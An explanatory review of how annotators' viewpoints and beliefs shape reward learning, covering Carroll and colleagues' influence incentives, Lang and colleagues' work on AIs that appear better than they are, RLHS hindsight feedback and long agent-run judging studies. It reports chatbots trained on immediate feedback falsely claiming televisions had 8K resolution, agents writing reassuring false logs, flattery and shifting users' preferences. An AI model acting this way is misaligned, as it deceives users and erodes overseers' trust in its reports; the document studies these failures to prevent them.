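In the paper's example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly, and every step costs 1. Trajectory A takes one step and B takes two, so their partial returns are −1 and −2, and the plain sum favours A. Someone who thinks moving left leads to a dead end prefers B. Someone who thinks a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right prefers A, because it seems to bring the robot close to the treasure.

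Suppose this second person is wrong about the grid. A system that has the correct grid, and assumes that annotators know it too and compare regret, will infer a large reward on the left. If the system instead assumes that annotators compare bootstrapped return, it can attribute the preference to the person's expectations, V, without changing the reward function, r.

In their alignment theorem, Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two axioms. First, some reward function must express the person's preferences between complete, endless futures, including uncertain ones. Second, the person must prefer one partial trajectory to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. They may imagine the wrong future, as long as they believe the starting point doesn't affect how often each situation occurs in the very long run. If both axioms hold, some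 pair of functions r and V accounts for all the person's choices between partial trajectories, and in every such pair, r correctly expresses what they want.

They also tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the other side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment shows that the method works if people judge this way, but it didn't test whether they do, because no real annotators took part.

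Assuming bootstrapped return is safer than assuming partial return. If people actually compare only the summed rewards within each clip, the model can still fit their choices by learning a V of zero everywhere. Assuming partial return when people use bootstrapped return can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose action a has a reward of 0 and leads to a situation from which the annotator expects 1, while action b has a reward of 0.5 and leads to one from which they expect −1. The annotator prefers the clip with a, because its bootstrapped return is 1 and the other clip's is −0.5. A system that assumes partial return may then conclude that a has the higher reward, if it sees this pair often enough.

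People may therefore prefer a good ending because of what they expect to happen next. Suppose an annotator never revises the −4 for the deletion, but concludes from the log that the agent is careful and values the good work they now expect from it at 6 points. Their score for the explained deletion is −4 + 1 + 3 + 6 = 6, the same as in a final-viewpoint judgement. The extra 6 points are for expected future work, so the annotator hasn't judged anything retroactively.

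Pairs that end in the same situation can distinguish the two explanations, because V(s_T) is equal for both trajectories and cancels out. For example, (delete, routine, explain) and (routine, routine, explain) might both end with the same files on the drive and equally good evidence of the agent's care. A final-viewpoint annotator scores them 6 and 5 and prefers the one with the deletion. An annotator who still counts the −4 for the deletion but expects good work scores them 6 and 11 and prefers the one without it. In the simulations, Marklund and Van Roy found that pairs with a shared ending also made learning faster.

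Without such pairs, a model with a V term can make the opposite error from an additive model. If every trajectory starts with an untouched drive, two readings fit the data equally well: the explanation is worth 9, or it is worth 3 and leads to a situation with a V of 6. Someone who adopts the second reading will treat the 6 points as an expectation and leave them out of the reward. The deletion then remains at −4, although the annotators think it was worth +2. The theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes that people compare all possible trajectories, including those that start after the explanation.

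Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who are unsure how the environment works and learn about it while watching a trajectory. But as long as an annotator's new beliefs affect only V, they change what the annotator expects next, not the value of what has already happened.

### Beliefs about the whole sequence

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, build final-viewpoint belief directly into the theory. Their annotator can't see everything the agent does. They see a sequence of observations, such as the lines of a log file, and use it to form a belief about what really happened. The score of a trajectory is then the average of its possible true values, weighted by that belief:

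score = Σ B(true sequence | all observations) × G(true sequence)

G is the value the sequence would have for someone who knew everything, and B is the probability the annotator gives to each possible sequence. B depends on all the observations, so a log at the end can change what the annotator believes about the first step, as in smoothing.

Suppose an annotator sees an unexplained deletion and thinks there is an even chance that the folder was a duplicate. The deletion then counts as 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1. If they conclude from the log that the folder was a duplicate, the deletion counts as +2, and the score uses this value instead of −1.

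The model covers changes in belief but not changes in what people want, because G stays the same. Lang and colleagues contrast their "stateless" annotator with Kausik and colleagues' annotator, who has a hidden state that changes over time, rather like an emotion. B can describe a careful reader of the log or someone who barely takes it in, so it doesn't have to be a sensible belief.

If the learning system wrongly assumes that annotators see everything, it learns how good a trajectory looks to them, which may differ from how good it is. Lang and colleagues prove that training on these scores can favour agents that appear better than they are. They assume that the system can give any score to each whole trajectory. A model that can only add up step rewards would also credit the revised value of the deletion to the log.

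The researchers then ask what a system could recover if it knew exactly how annotators form their beliefs. Even unlimited comparisons may not fully determine G. Adding the same constant to G for every trajectory is harmless and leaves annotators' choices unchanged. A change to G that averages to zero under every belief the annotator might form also leaves the choices unchanged, but it is a serious problem because it may affect which behaviour is best. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*, counting only those that a reward function on single situations could produce.

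For example, suppose the log looks the same whether or not the agent compared the two folders. The annotator thinks there is an 80% chance that it did, and gives the trajectory a score of 6. The trajectory might be worth 6 in either case, or it might be worth 8 with the comparison and −2 without it, since 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6. If no other observation distinguishes the two cases, we can't tell which set of values is right, however many answers we collect.

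Two of the researchers' examples show that the ambiguity can arise in one task but not in a similar one. In the first, an agent installs graphics software and can choose to suppress error messages. A successful installation looks the same to the annotator either way, so their choices reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. In the second, an agent installs a programming package and can choose between a brief log and a long one. Here the annotator's choices determine G up to a constant.

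When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered G, which matters because nobody would know an annotator's beliefs exactly. In four simulated cases, a system that did not account for the annotator's limited view never found the best behaviour, while one given the annotator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity remained in that case.

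These simulations specified the annotator's beliefs, but researchers would have to measure or assume the beliefs of real people. Lang and colleagues doubt that people form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. They suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them, such as whether any files are missing.

### Beliefs that stop at each step

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, also use beliefs, but the beliefs belong to the learning system and not to the annotator. The system can't see the true situation, so it first learns a model of how situations change and what they look like. It then uses this model to estimate the situation at each step of a trajectory, and calculates the expected reward:

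b_t(s) = P(situation s at step t | observations and actions up to step t)

expected reward at step t = Σ b_t(s) × r(s, action)

These beliefs are filtered, because b_t uses nothing that came after step t. The system adds up the features of the steps under these beliefs and fits the Bradley–Terry rule to the totals. In the folder example with even odds, it would value the deletion at −1 even if it later became clear from the log that the folder was a duplicate, while a final-viewpoint annotator would count it as +2. The method therefore suits annotators who judge step by step, provided their beliefs resemble the system's. The paper uses smoothing to estimate the model of the environment, but not to score trajectories.

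Zolnouri and Cayci do support including history in the reward model. Two histories can lead to the same observation yet justify different beliefs about the situation. A reward model that uses only the current observation has to treat them alike, while one that uses beliefs can distinguish them. The second model could therefore give the same explanation one reward after a deletion and another after routine work.

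The paper's error bound separates two main sources of error. The error from a limited number of comparisons shrinks as annotators give more answers, but the error from an inaccurate model of the environment doesn't, because the system's estimates of the situations that the annotators compared stay wrong. If the annotators judged from the end, filtered beliefs would cause a further error that more answers wouldn't reduce, and the paper doesn't analyse this error.

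The guarantee also requires the past's effect on the environment to fade fairly quickly, so that early errors in belief fade too. Specifically, any two situations must lead to sufficiently similar probabilities for what comes next. A permanent fact, such as whether a deleted folder was a duplicate, doesn't meet this condition. The proof doesn't cover such a case, but the method might still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

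### Peaks and endings in reward learning

The peak-end rule would also cause errors in an additive model. An annotator who applies the rule to momentary values scores a deletion alone at −4, and a deletion followed by a routine step at (−4 + 1) / 2 = −1.5, so the routine step seems to be worth 2.5. When the same step follows another routine step, the score stays at 1, so it seems to be worth nothing. Any mild step after a bad one improves this annotator's score, whether or not it explains anything. Comparing an explanation with an equally pleasant but uninformative ending could therefore help to distinguish this pattern from reinterpretation.

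*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) applies a version of the peak-end idea to reward learning. It uses 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. When they disliked what the arm was doing, they could stop it and show it a better movement. The paper compares two assumptions about how people valued the robot's behaviour before they stepped in. One is that the value fell steadily until the correction, and the other, inspired by the peak-end rule, is that it rose to a peak and then dropped.

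Each assumption yields a set of preferences between neighbouring moments. For example, if the value was falling, the person must have preferred each moment to the next. Nobody observed when the peak occurred, so the second method alternates between estimating its time and refitting the values. The two learned value functions were then used to infer where the person wanted the robot to go and to predict how soon they would intervene.

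| Assumption about value before a correction | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicting the time of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 0.159 ± 0.027 | 0.938 ± 0.027 seconds |
| Peak, then drop | 0.239 ± 0.064 | 1.109 ± 0.027 seconds |

KL divergence measures how far the inferred probabilities for the goal are from the target, with 0 as a perfect match. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. A steady fall did better on both tasks, though the difference is clearer for timing because the intervals for the goal overlap. The second method also had to estimate more, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

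This result is hardly evidence against the peak-end rule. The rule describes how people weight remembered moments when they rate a whole experience, whatever its shape. Wang and Fitzgerald's two assumptions are about how value changes from moment to moment before someone interrupts. Nobody in the analysis rated a whole trajectory after it had ended, and people intervened when they were dissatisfied, so we would expect value to fall just before the correction under either assumption. The result suggests that a steady decline is the better default for predicting when people will correct a robot. To test the peak-end rule as a model of annotators, researchers would have to fit it to people's verdicts on complete trajectories and compare its predictions with those of a plain sum.

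## What systems learn to do under final-viewpoint judgement, and other ways to ask

Even if a reward model predicts annotators' verdicts perfectly, a system trained on it can raise its score in two ways. It can behave better, or it can bring the judge round to a viewpoint from which the same behaviour looks better. How well the second way works depends on whose viewpoint supplies the values. Carroll and colleagues call the stepwise sum *real-time reward* and the final-viewpoint sum *final reward*. A third option, *initial reward*, values every step from θ0, the viewpoint the person held before the system did anything:

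Initial reward: Σ R_θ0(step t)

Each of the three is a possible *objective*, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible.

The motive for final reward is that people generally refine their evaluations over time. But the formula rewards the system for any change of viewpoint that raises the final score, however the change came about and whether or not it was a refinement.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

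In the paper's example of Bob, an AI system chooses at every step between showing him conspiracy material and doing nothing. Showing him the material makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his natural viewpoint, which is also where he starts. He values the two actions as follows:

| Bob's viewpoint | Value of being shown the material | Value of the system doing nothing |
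|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system acts only once. Under real-time reward, the natural Bob judges the action, so showing him the material scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. Under final reward, Bob judges the action as the person he is at the end. Showing him the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values it at 100, while doing nothing leaves him as the natural Bob, who values that at 10. Final reward therefore favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist even when the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward, is one.

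Real-time reward favours constant influence only over longer horizons, because the first step earns −100. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10H.

| Horizon | Real-time: influence / nothing | Final: influence / nothing | Initial: influence / nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 / 10 | 100 / 10 | −100 / 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 / 20 | 200 / 20 | −200 / 20 |
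| 3 steps | 100 / 30 | 300 / 30 | −300 / 30 |

From the third step on, real-time reward also favours influence. The paper proves a more general version of this for simple cases in which the system can make one permanent change to a person's viewpoint. If the change would raise the person's long-run average reward, real-time reward favours it over any sufficiently long horizon, because the continuing gain eventually exceeds the one-time loss.

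The strength of Bob's original objection matters only under real-time reward. If he valued being shown the material at −1,000,000 instead of −100, influencing him would take more than 11,000 steps to produce a higher total reward than not influencing him. Under final reward, influence would still score higher from the first step, by 100 to 10, because Bob no longer holds the viewpoint that objects to it when the judgement is made.

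A defender of real-time reward could argue that if the change is that bad for Bob, he should score it lower when more steps lie ahead. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two would keep adjusting their scores to outweigh each other's. Real-time reward also requires a point to mean the same to the earlier and later Bob, which Carroll and colleagues don't assume.

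The payoffs alone don't show whether the influence is bad. In a second example with the same payoffs, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has some energy, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would approve of this nudge and disapprove of what happens to Bob, but maximizing final reward favours influence in both cases, and no formula based only on the payoffs could treat them differently.

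Influence can also be much less dramatic. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that cooks with a person in the video game Overcooked. A finished soup is worth 25 points and takes three onion deliveries and one plate delivery. The person gets up to one extra point for every delivery of the kind they enjoy, and comes to enjoy whichever task they do. A soup can therefore earn 26 points with someone who loves only plates and 28 with someone who loves only onions. This gives a robot that maximises final reward, or real-time reward, a reason to block the plates until the person gives in, delivers onions and learns to like it.

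### Keeping people as they were

If behaviour is judged from the initial viewpoint, the system gains nothing by winning Bob over, because his later opinions don't count. This protects Bob only because he starts with his natural viewpoint. If he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wants, initial reward would favour showing him conspiracy material forever. If he later stopped believing the theories, the system would have a reason to change him back.

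Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot is trained on what he wanted at the start. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have begun to question them. Asking him again every few months may not help, because by then the chatbot has had months to keep his preferences from changing.

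Initial reward can even lead people to abandon the viewpoint it is based on. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that acts on his ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then values every further step at −10.

Final reward does better than initial reward in one of the paper's examples, where a website can show a user news or clickbait. The user initially responds more to clickbait, but it leaves them disillusioned with the site. Initial reward favours clickbait because it leaves out the disillusioned user's judgement. Final reward favours news, and the later viewpoint is worth having here because the user has learned from experience what was wrong with the clickbait.

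The paper proposes a more cautious rule, which accepts a way of acting only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing from every viewpoint they could come to hold. This protects Bob, because he rejects the conspiracy material from his natural viewpoint. But Diana, when tired, also rejects the nudge, so the rule would never allow the trainer to help her.

### When ordinary training resembles final reward

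The claim that standard training from human preferences resembles final reward rests on the conjecture that annotators judge retroactively, and on several further assumptions. Carroll and colleagues first describe the ideal case, in which three things hold:

- The system can tell from what it observes which viewpoint the person holds.
- Viewpoints change in the same way in different people.
- Training covers the situations and viewpoints that the system will meet in use.

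The first assumption is fairly plausible for a website that records everything a user clicks on. It fails for an annotator who watches a recording of an agent, because the recording contains no information about the annotator. The paper instead assumes that all annotators return to a common starting viewpoint, θ0, before each trajectory. If they do, and if they also react alike, their final viewpoint depends only on the trajectory. The reward model can then learn which trajectories end in approval without representing anybody's viewpoint.

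Real annotators may not return fully to their starting viewpoint before each new sequence. Someone who has just caught one agent writing a false log will probably distrust the next agent's log, even if it is honest. Two people could then watch the same explained deletion and value it differently at the end because of what each had seen before. A reward model without access to that history has to fit a mixture of their viewpoints. Carroll and colleagues compare such a mixture to a single fixed viewpoint that perhaps nobody holds, and expect it to create influence incentives of its own.

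The label "final reward" also depends on what counts as a step, even when the annotators and data are the same. If each word fragment of a chatbot's answer is a step, an annotator who has read the whole answer judges every step from the end. If the whole answer is one step, the same training optimises only one step ahead, and the paper classes it as *myopic reward*, which ignores the future.

When annotators judge recordings, the system being trained has an incentive to influence the annotators, not the people in the recordings. In the shared drive example, a reassuring log raises the score because it reassures whoever reads it, and an agent trained this way may keep writing reassuring logs for its users. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbots could learn to flatter, sound authoritative and hide information in this way. These habits would also raise scores if annotators judged step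 by step, since early flattery can make them see everything after it more favourably, so finding such habits doesn't confirm the conjecture.

### Asking after the consequences

An annotator who judges at the end of the trajectory, after reading the agent's log, still knows about the deletion only from the agent. If they waited until a colleague went looking for the project, they would be judging after the consequences, and could learn from a source other than the agent whether anything was missing.

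Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the difference with chatbots that advise customers. In their main setting, a customer chooses among three products and has one requirement, for example a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the products' features, but the customer has to ask. The customer's true utility is:

- 0 if they buy nothing
- −1 if they buy something that doesn't meet the requirement
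- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, if the purchase does meet it

Under *immediate feedback*, the judge rates the service once the customer has decided. Under *hindsight feedback*, the judge first learns how the purchase turned out. During training, a large language model played the customer and the judge and simulated the outcome. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

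Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that pleased the simulated customers but misled them. One version ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average true utility of −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight feedback instead, its rating was lower, at 0.41, but its utility was higher, at 0.18. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none of the three had it.

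The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 real people in ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used one chatbot and ten used the other. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

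| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before people knew the outcome of their purchase, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings showed no significant correlation with how well the purchase served them. Once they learned the outcome, that chatbot's average rating fell by more than a point, while the other's hardly changed.

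The second rating was bound to track true utility to some extent, because utility was defined by whether the product met the requirement, and participants had just learned whether it did. The first rating, given at the end of the conversation, is more informative. Participants had heard everything the chatbot had to say, but their satisfaction was still poor evidence that its advice was good.

### Why the later viewpoint helped

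Liang and colleagues explain the result by comparing two expected values. Both use the same utility, but they take it over different beliefs about the world:

foresight value = expected utility according to what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility according to a model of what actually follows

The chatbot's words directly affect the first set of beliefs. Suppose that no television on offer has 8K resolution and that a suitable one at the asking price would be worth 0.8 to the customer. If the chatbot lies and the customer is 95% sure that the television qualifies, the lie's foresight value is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.71. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the lie. In hindsight, the lie is worth −1 and the truth is still worth 0.

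The later information helped because it came from outside the conversation. If the judge had waited an hour and still believed the chatbot, the lie would have scored as well as before.

The method also assumes that the customer wants the same thing throughout. It corrects beliefs, so it would not help Bob, who would still value the conspiracy material at 100 after living with the consequences, or help with a chatbot that persuaded customers to stop caring about resolution.

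Outcome bias could still lead a judge to rate the chatbot poorly when it honestly says the resolution is unknown and the customer takes a chance and loses. This is less serious in training than in a court, because good and bad luck should largely even out over thousands of cases. But the training data may not include very rare disasters.

### If the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes because exposing real people to bad advice just to collect their ratings would be slow and often unethical. They argue that errors in the simulation don't reward the chatbot for lying, provided the errors don't depend on its output.

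In the television example, let e be the chance that the simulation wrongly shows an unsuitable television as suitable. Lying then earns an average of 0.8e − (1 − e) = 1.8e − 1, and honesty earns 0. Lying beats honesty only if e is above about 0.56, so even a rather poor simulation would discourage it. But if the simulation uses the conversation and treats the chatbot's claims as true, e rises whenever the chatbot lies, and the incentive to lie returns. The researchers point out that when the simulator is a language model, leaving the conversation out of its prompt can avoid this.

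They also replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model. The smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, but the chatbot trained with it still reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when trained with the large simulator and −0.71 when trained on immediate feedback.

A constant error can still teach bad advice without teaching dishonesty. If the simulation always assumed that products last ten years, the chatbot would have no reason to recommend durable ones. The same applies to consequences that lie beyond the simulated period. In the paper's theory, later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, and if rewards vary within a range of width r, everything after N steps can change the comparison between two chatbots by at most:

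γ^(N+1) × r / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and r = 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.13 after 40, so a judge who looks back too soon can still rank the two wrongly. Liang and colleagues also concede that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

### What each way of asking captures

Asking people after the consequences have occurred is only one alternative to asking for a verdict at the end. When people answer determines what they can know and how much their answer can still reflect their earlier viewpoint.

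| Way of asking | What the person has seen | What the answer captures best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback during the behaviour | The steps so far | The value of a step from the viewpoint of the moment | Later facts that change what the step was |
| Comparison of short clips | A second or two of each behaviour | Local skill, such as smooth movement | Anything whose meaning depends on the rest of the run |
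| Looping videos side by side | Both videos, as often as the person likes | A comparison with every part open to review | First reactions, which mix with knowledge of the ending |
| One verdict on a full run | Everything in the recording | Whether the run as a whole was acceptable | Which steps mattered, and from which viewpoint |
| A verdict after the consequences | The run and what followed | Whether the behaviour served the person | Whether the agent was careful or just lucky |

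The first method has a fairly long history in robotics and reinforcement learning. In TAMER, which was in use by 2013, a person gives an agent feedback while watching it act. Carroll and colleagues class this as similar to real-time reward, because each response comes from the viewpoint the person holds at that step. A modern equivalent would be a chatbot whose users rate every reply as it arrives.

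Live feedback would change what the agent in the shared drive learns, because it rewards the agent for explaining itself before it acts. The watcher gives the deletion −4 if the log comes afterwards but +2 if it comes first. A final-viewpoint verdict gives the deletion +2 either way, so the agent gains nothing by explaining first. If nobody can undo an action, an explanation in advance is far more useful, because the watcher can still object.

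Bewley and Lecue showed their looping videos side by side because people who watched them in sequence might judge the second against the first. They did not test whether the looping or the side-by-side layout worked as intended. They also warn that people may judge an agent on what it nearly did, such as a crash it narrowly avoided, and replaying the video does not prevent that.

Their method divides the estimated value of each whole trajectory evenly over its steps, which makes the weighting of steps especially important. If an annotator likes a video only for its last second, each earlier second gets as much credit as the last.

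### Judging long agent runs

By 2026, researchers were asking people to judge runs far longer than those clips. The runs in *OSReward* last up to 100 steps. Labelling 1,019 of them took about 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run, including three independent readings and reviews of difficult cases.

The instructions told annotators how to take the outcome into account. An agent failed if it gave the correct answer without obtaining or checking it on the computer, so a lucky guess could not pass. Annotators also marked what had gone wrong in failed runs, and rated successful ones for wasted steps and for how well the actions matched the task. A system can learn more from these labels than from a single verdict, but annotators gave them after reading the whole run, so the labels don't record how any step looked at the time.

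The study also tested 27 AI models as judges, giving each the text of the whole run and the last five screenshots. The most accurate model agreed with the human verdict on 89.7% of all runs, but on only 69.7% of a harder set of 284. Marking every run in that set as a failure would have scored about the same. Two-thirds of the errors across all models were unfinished tasks accepted as successes.

Their verdicts depended heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of its thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5 to 7%. A failed run was therefore particularly likely to pass if it ended with a confident claim of success. Training on such verdicts would reward the false log in the shared drive, even if the judge had reviewed the earlier steps.

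In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 computer science students to look back from a known failure. The students read the task, the complete history and the result of an automatic check, then named the step where the run went wrong, defined as the earliest step to introduce a decisive error that nobody repaired by the end. The final collection contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, and in half of them at least 48 steps follow the error.

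In one run, a team of agents planning a trip mistook the nightly price of accommodation for the price of two nights. Later checks corrected a different budget mistake but not this one. The mistaken step looks like ordinary record-keeping until someone compares the finished plan with the pricing rule, so anyone who stuck to their first impression of every step would never find the mistake.

But knowing the outcome didn't lead people to the same step. Before experts resolved the disagreements, the researchers compared 310 pairs of independent answers:

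| Distance between the two chosen steps | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| 1 to 5 steps apart | 10.0% |
| 6 to 20 steps apart | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% |

The 40.3% agreement is far better than chance in runs of this length. But almost as many pairs were more than 20 steps apart, so most disagreements weren't about exactly where a mistake began. Two people can agree that a run failed and still revalue quite different steps. All the annotators knew the outcome, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed more or less without knowing it. They also had to say which step caused the failure, and an annotator may think a step was bad without blaming it for the result.

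Automated methods can separate the two conditions more cleanly, since a model can score a step without seeing what came later. *DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used two automated methods as baselines for its own system. In the *all-at-once* method, a model sees the complete run and assesses every action. In the *step-by-step* method, the model assesses each action using only the history up to that point, without the action's result or anything later. Neither method tells the model whether the run passed its final test.

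The researchers gave the assessments to the agent as feedback and let it try the same task again from the start. They did this with four agents on up to 89 computer tasks, three times each.

| Agent | First attempt | Retry after all-at-once feedback | Retry after step-by-step feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 44.57% | 44.57% | 42.70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.44% | 62.14% | 65.43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.54% | 73.03% | 73.03% |
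| Kimi K2.6 | 39.33% | 47.94% | 46.82% |

Hindsight brought no consistent advantage. The largest gap was eight of 243 attempts, for DeepSeek, and the gaps for MiniMax and Kimi were five and three of 267. But the comparison measures how useful the feedback was for a retry, and an assessment can be accurate without helping the agent do better.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model was slightly better at finding the decisive error when it read the full record at once. It named the correct step in 7.6% of runs, compared with 5.3% when it went through the record in sequence. Reading the full record at once worked better in all five groups of tasks, but both methods usually failed.

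Liu and colleagues' system did better than both baselines with all four agents, reaching pass rates between 50.94% and 75.66%. It groups actions into subtasks and keeps a list of unresolved problems. If a file is missing early on, the problem stays on the list until a later observation shows that the file exists, and a claim that all is well isn't enough to remove it. The system therefore looks back selectively, reassessing an early step only when there is evidence for doing so. It also shortens the record and leaves out repeated attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from requiring evidence.
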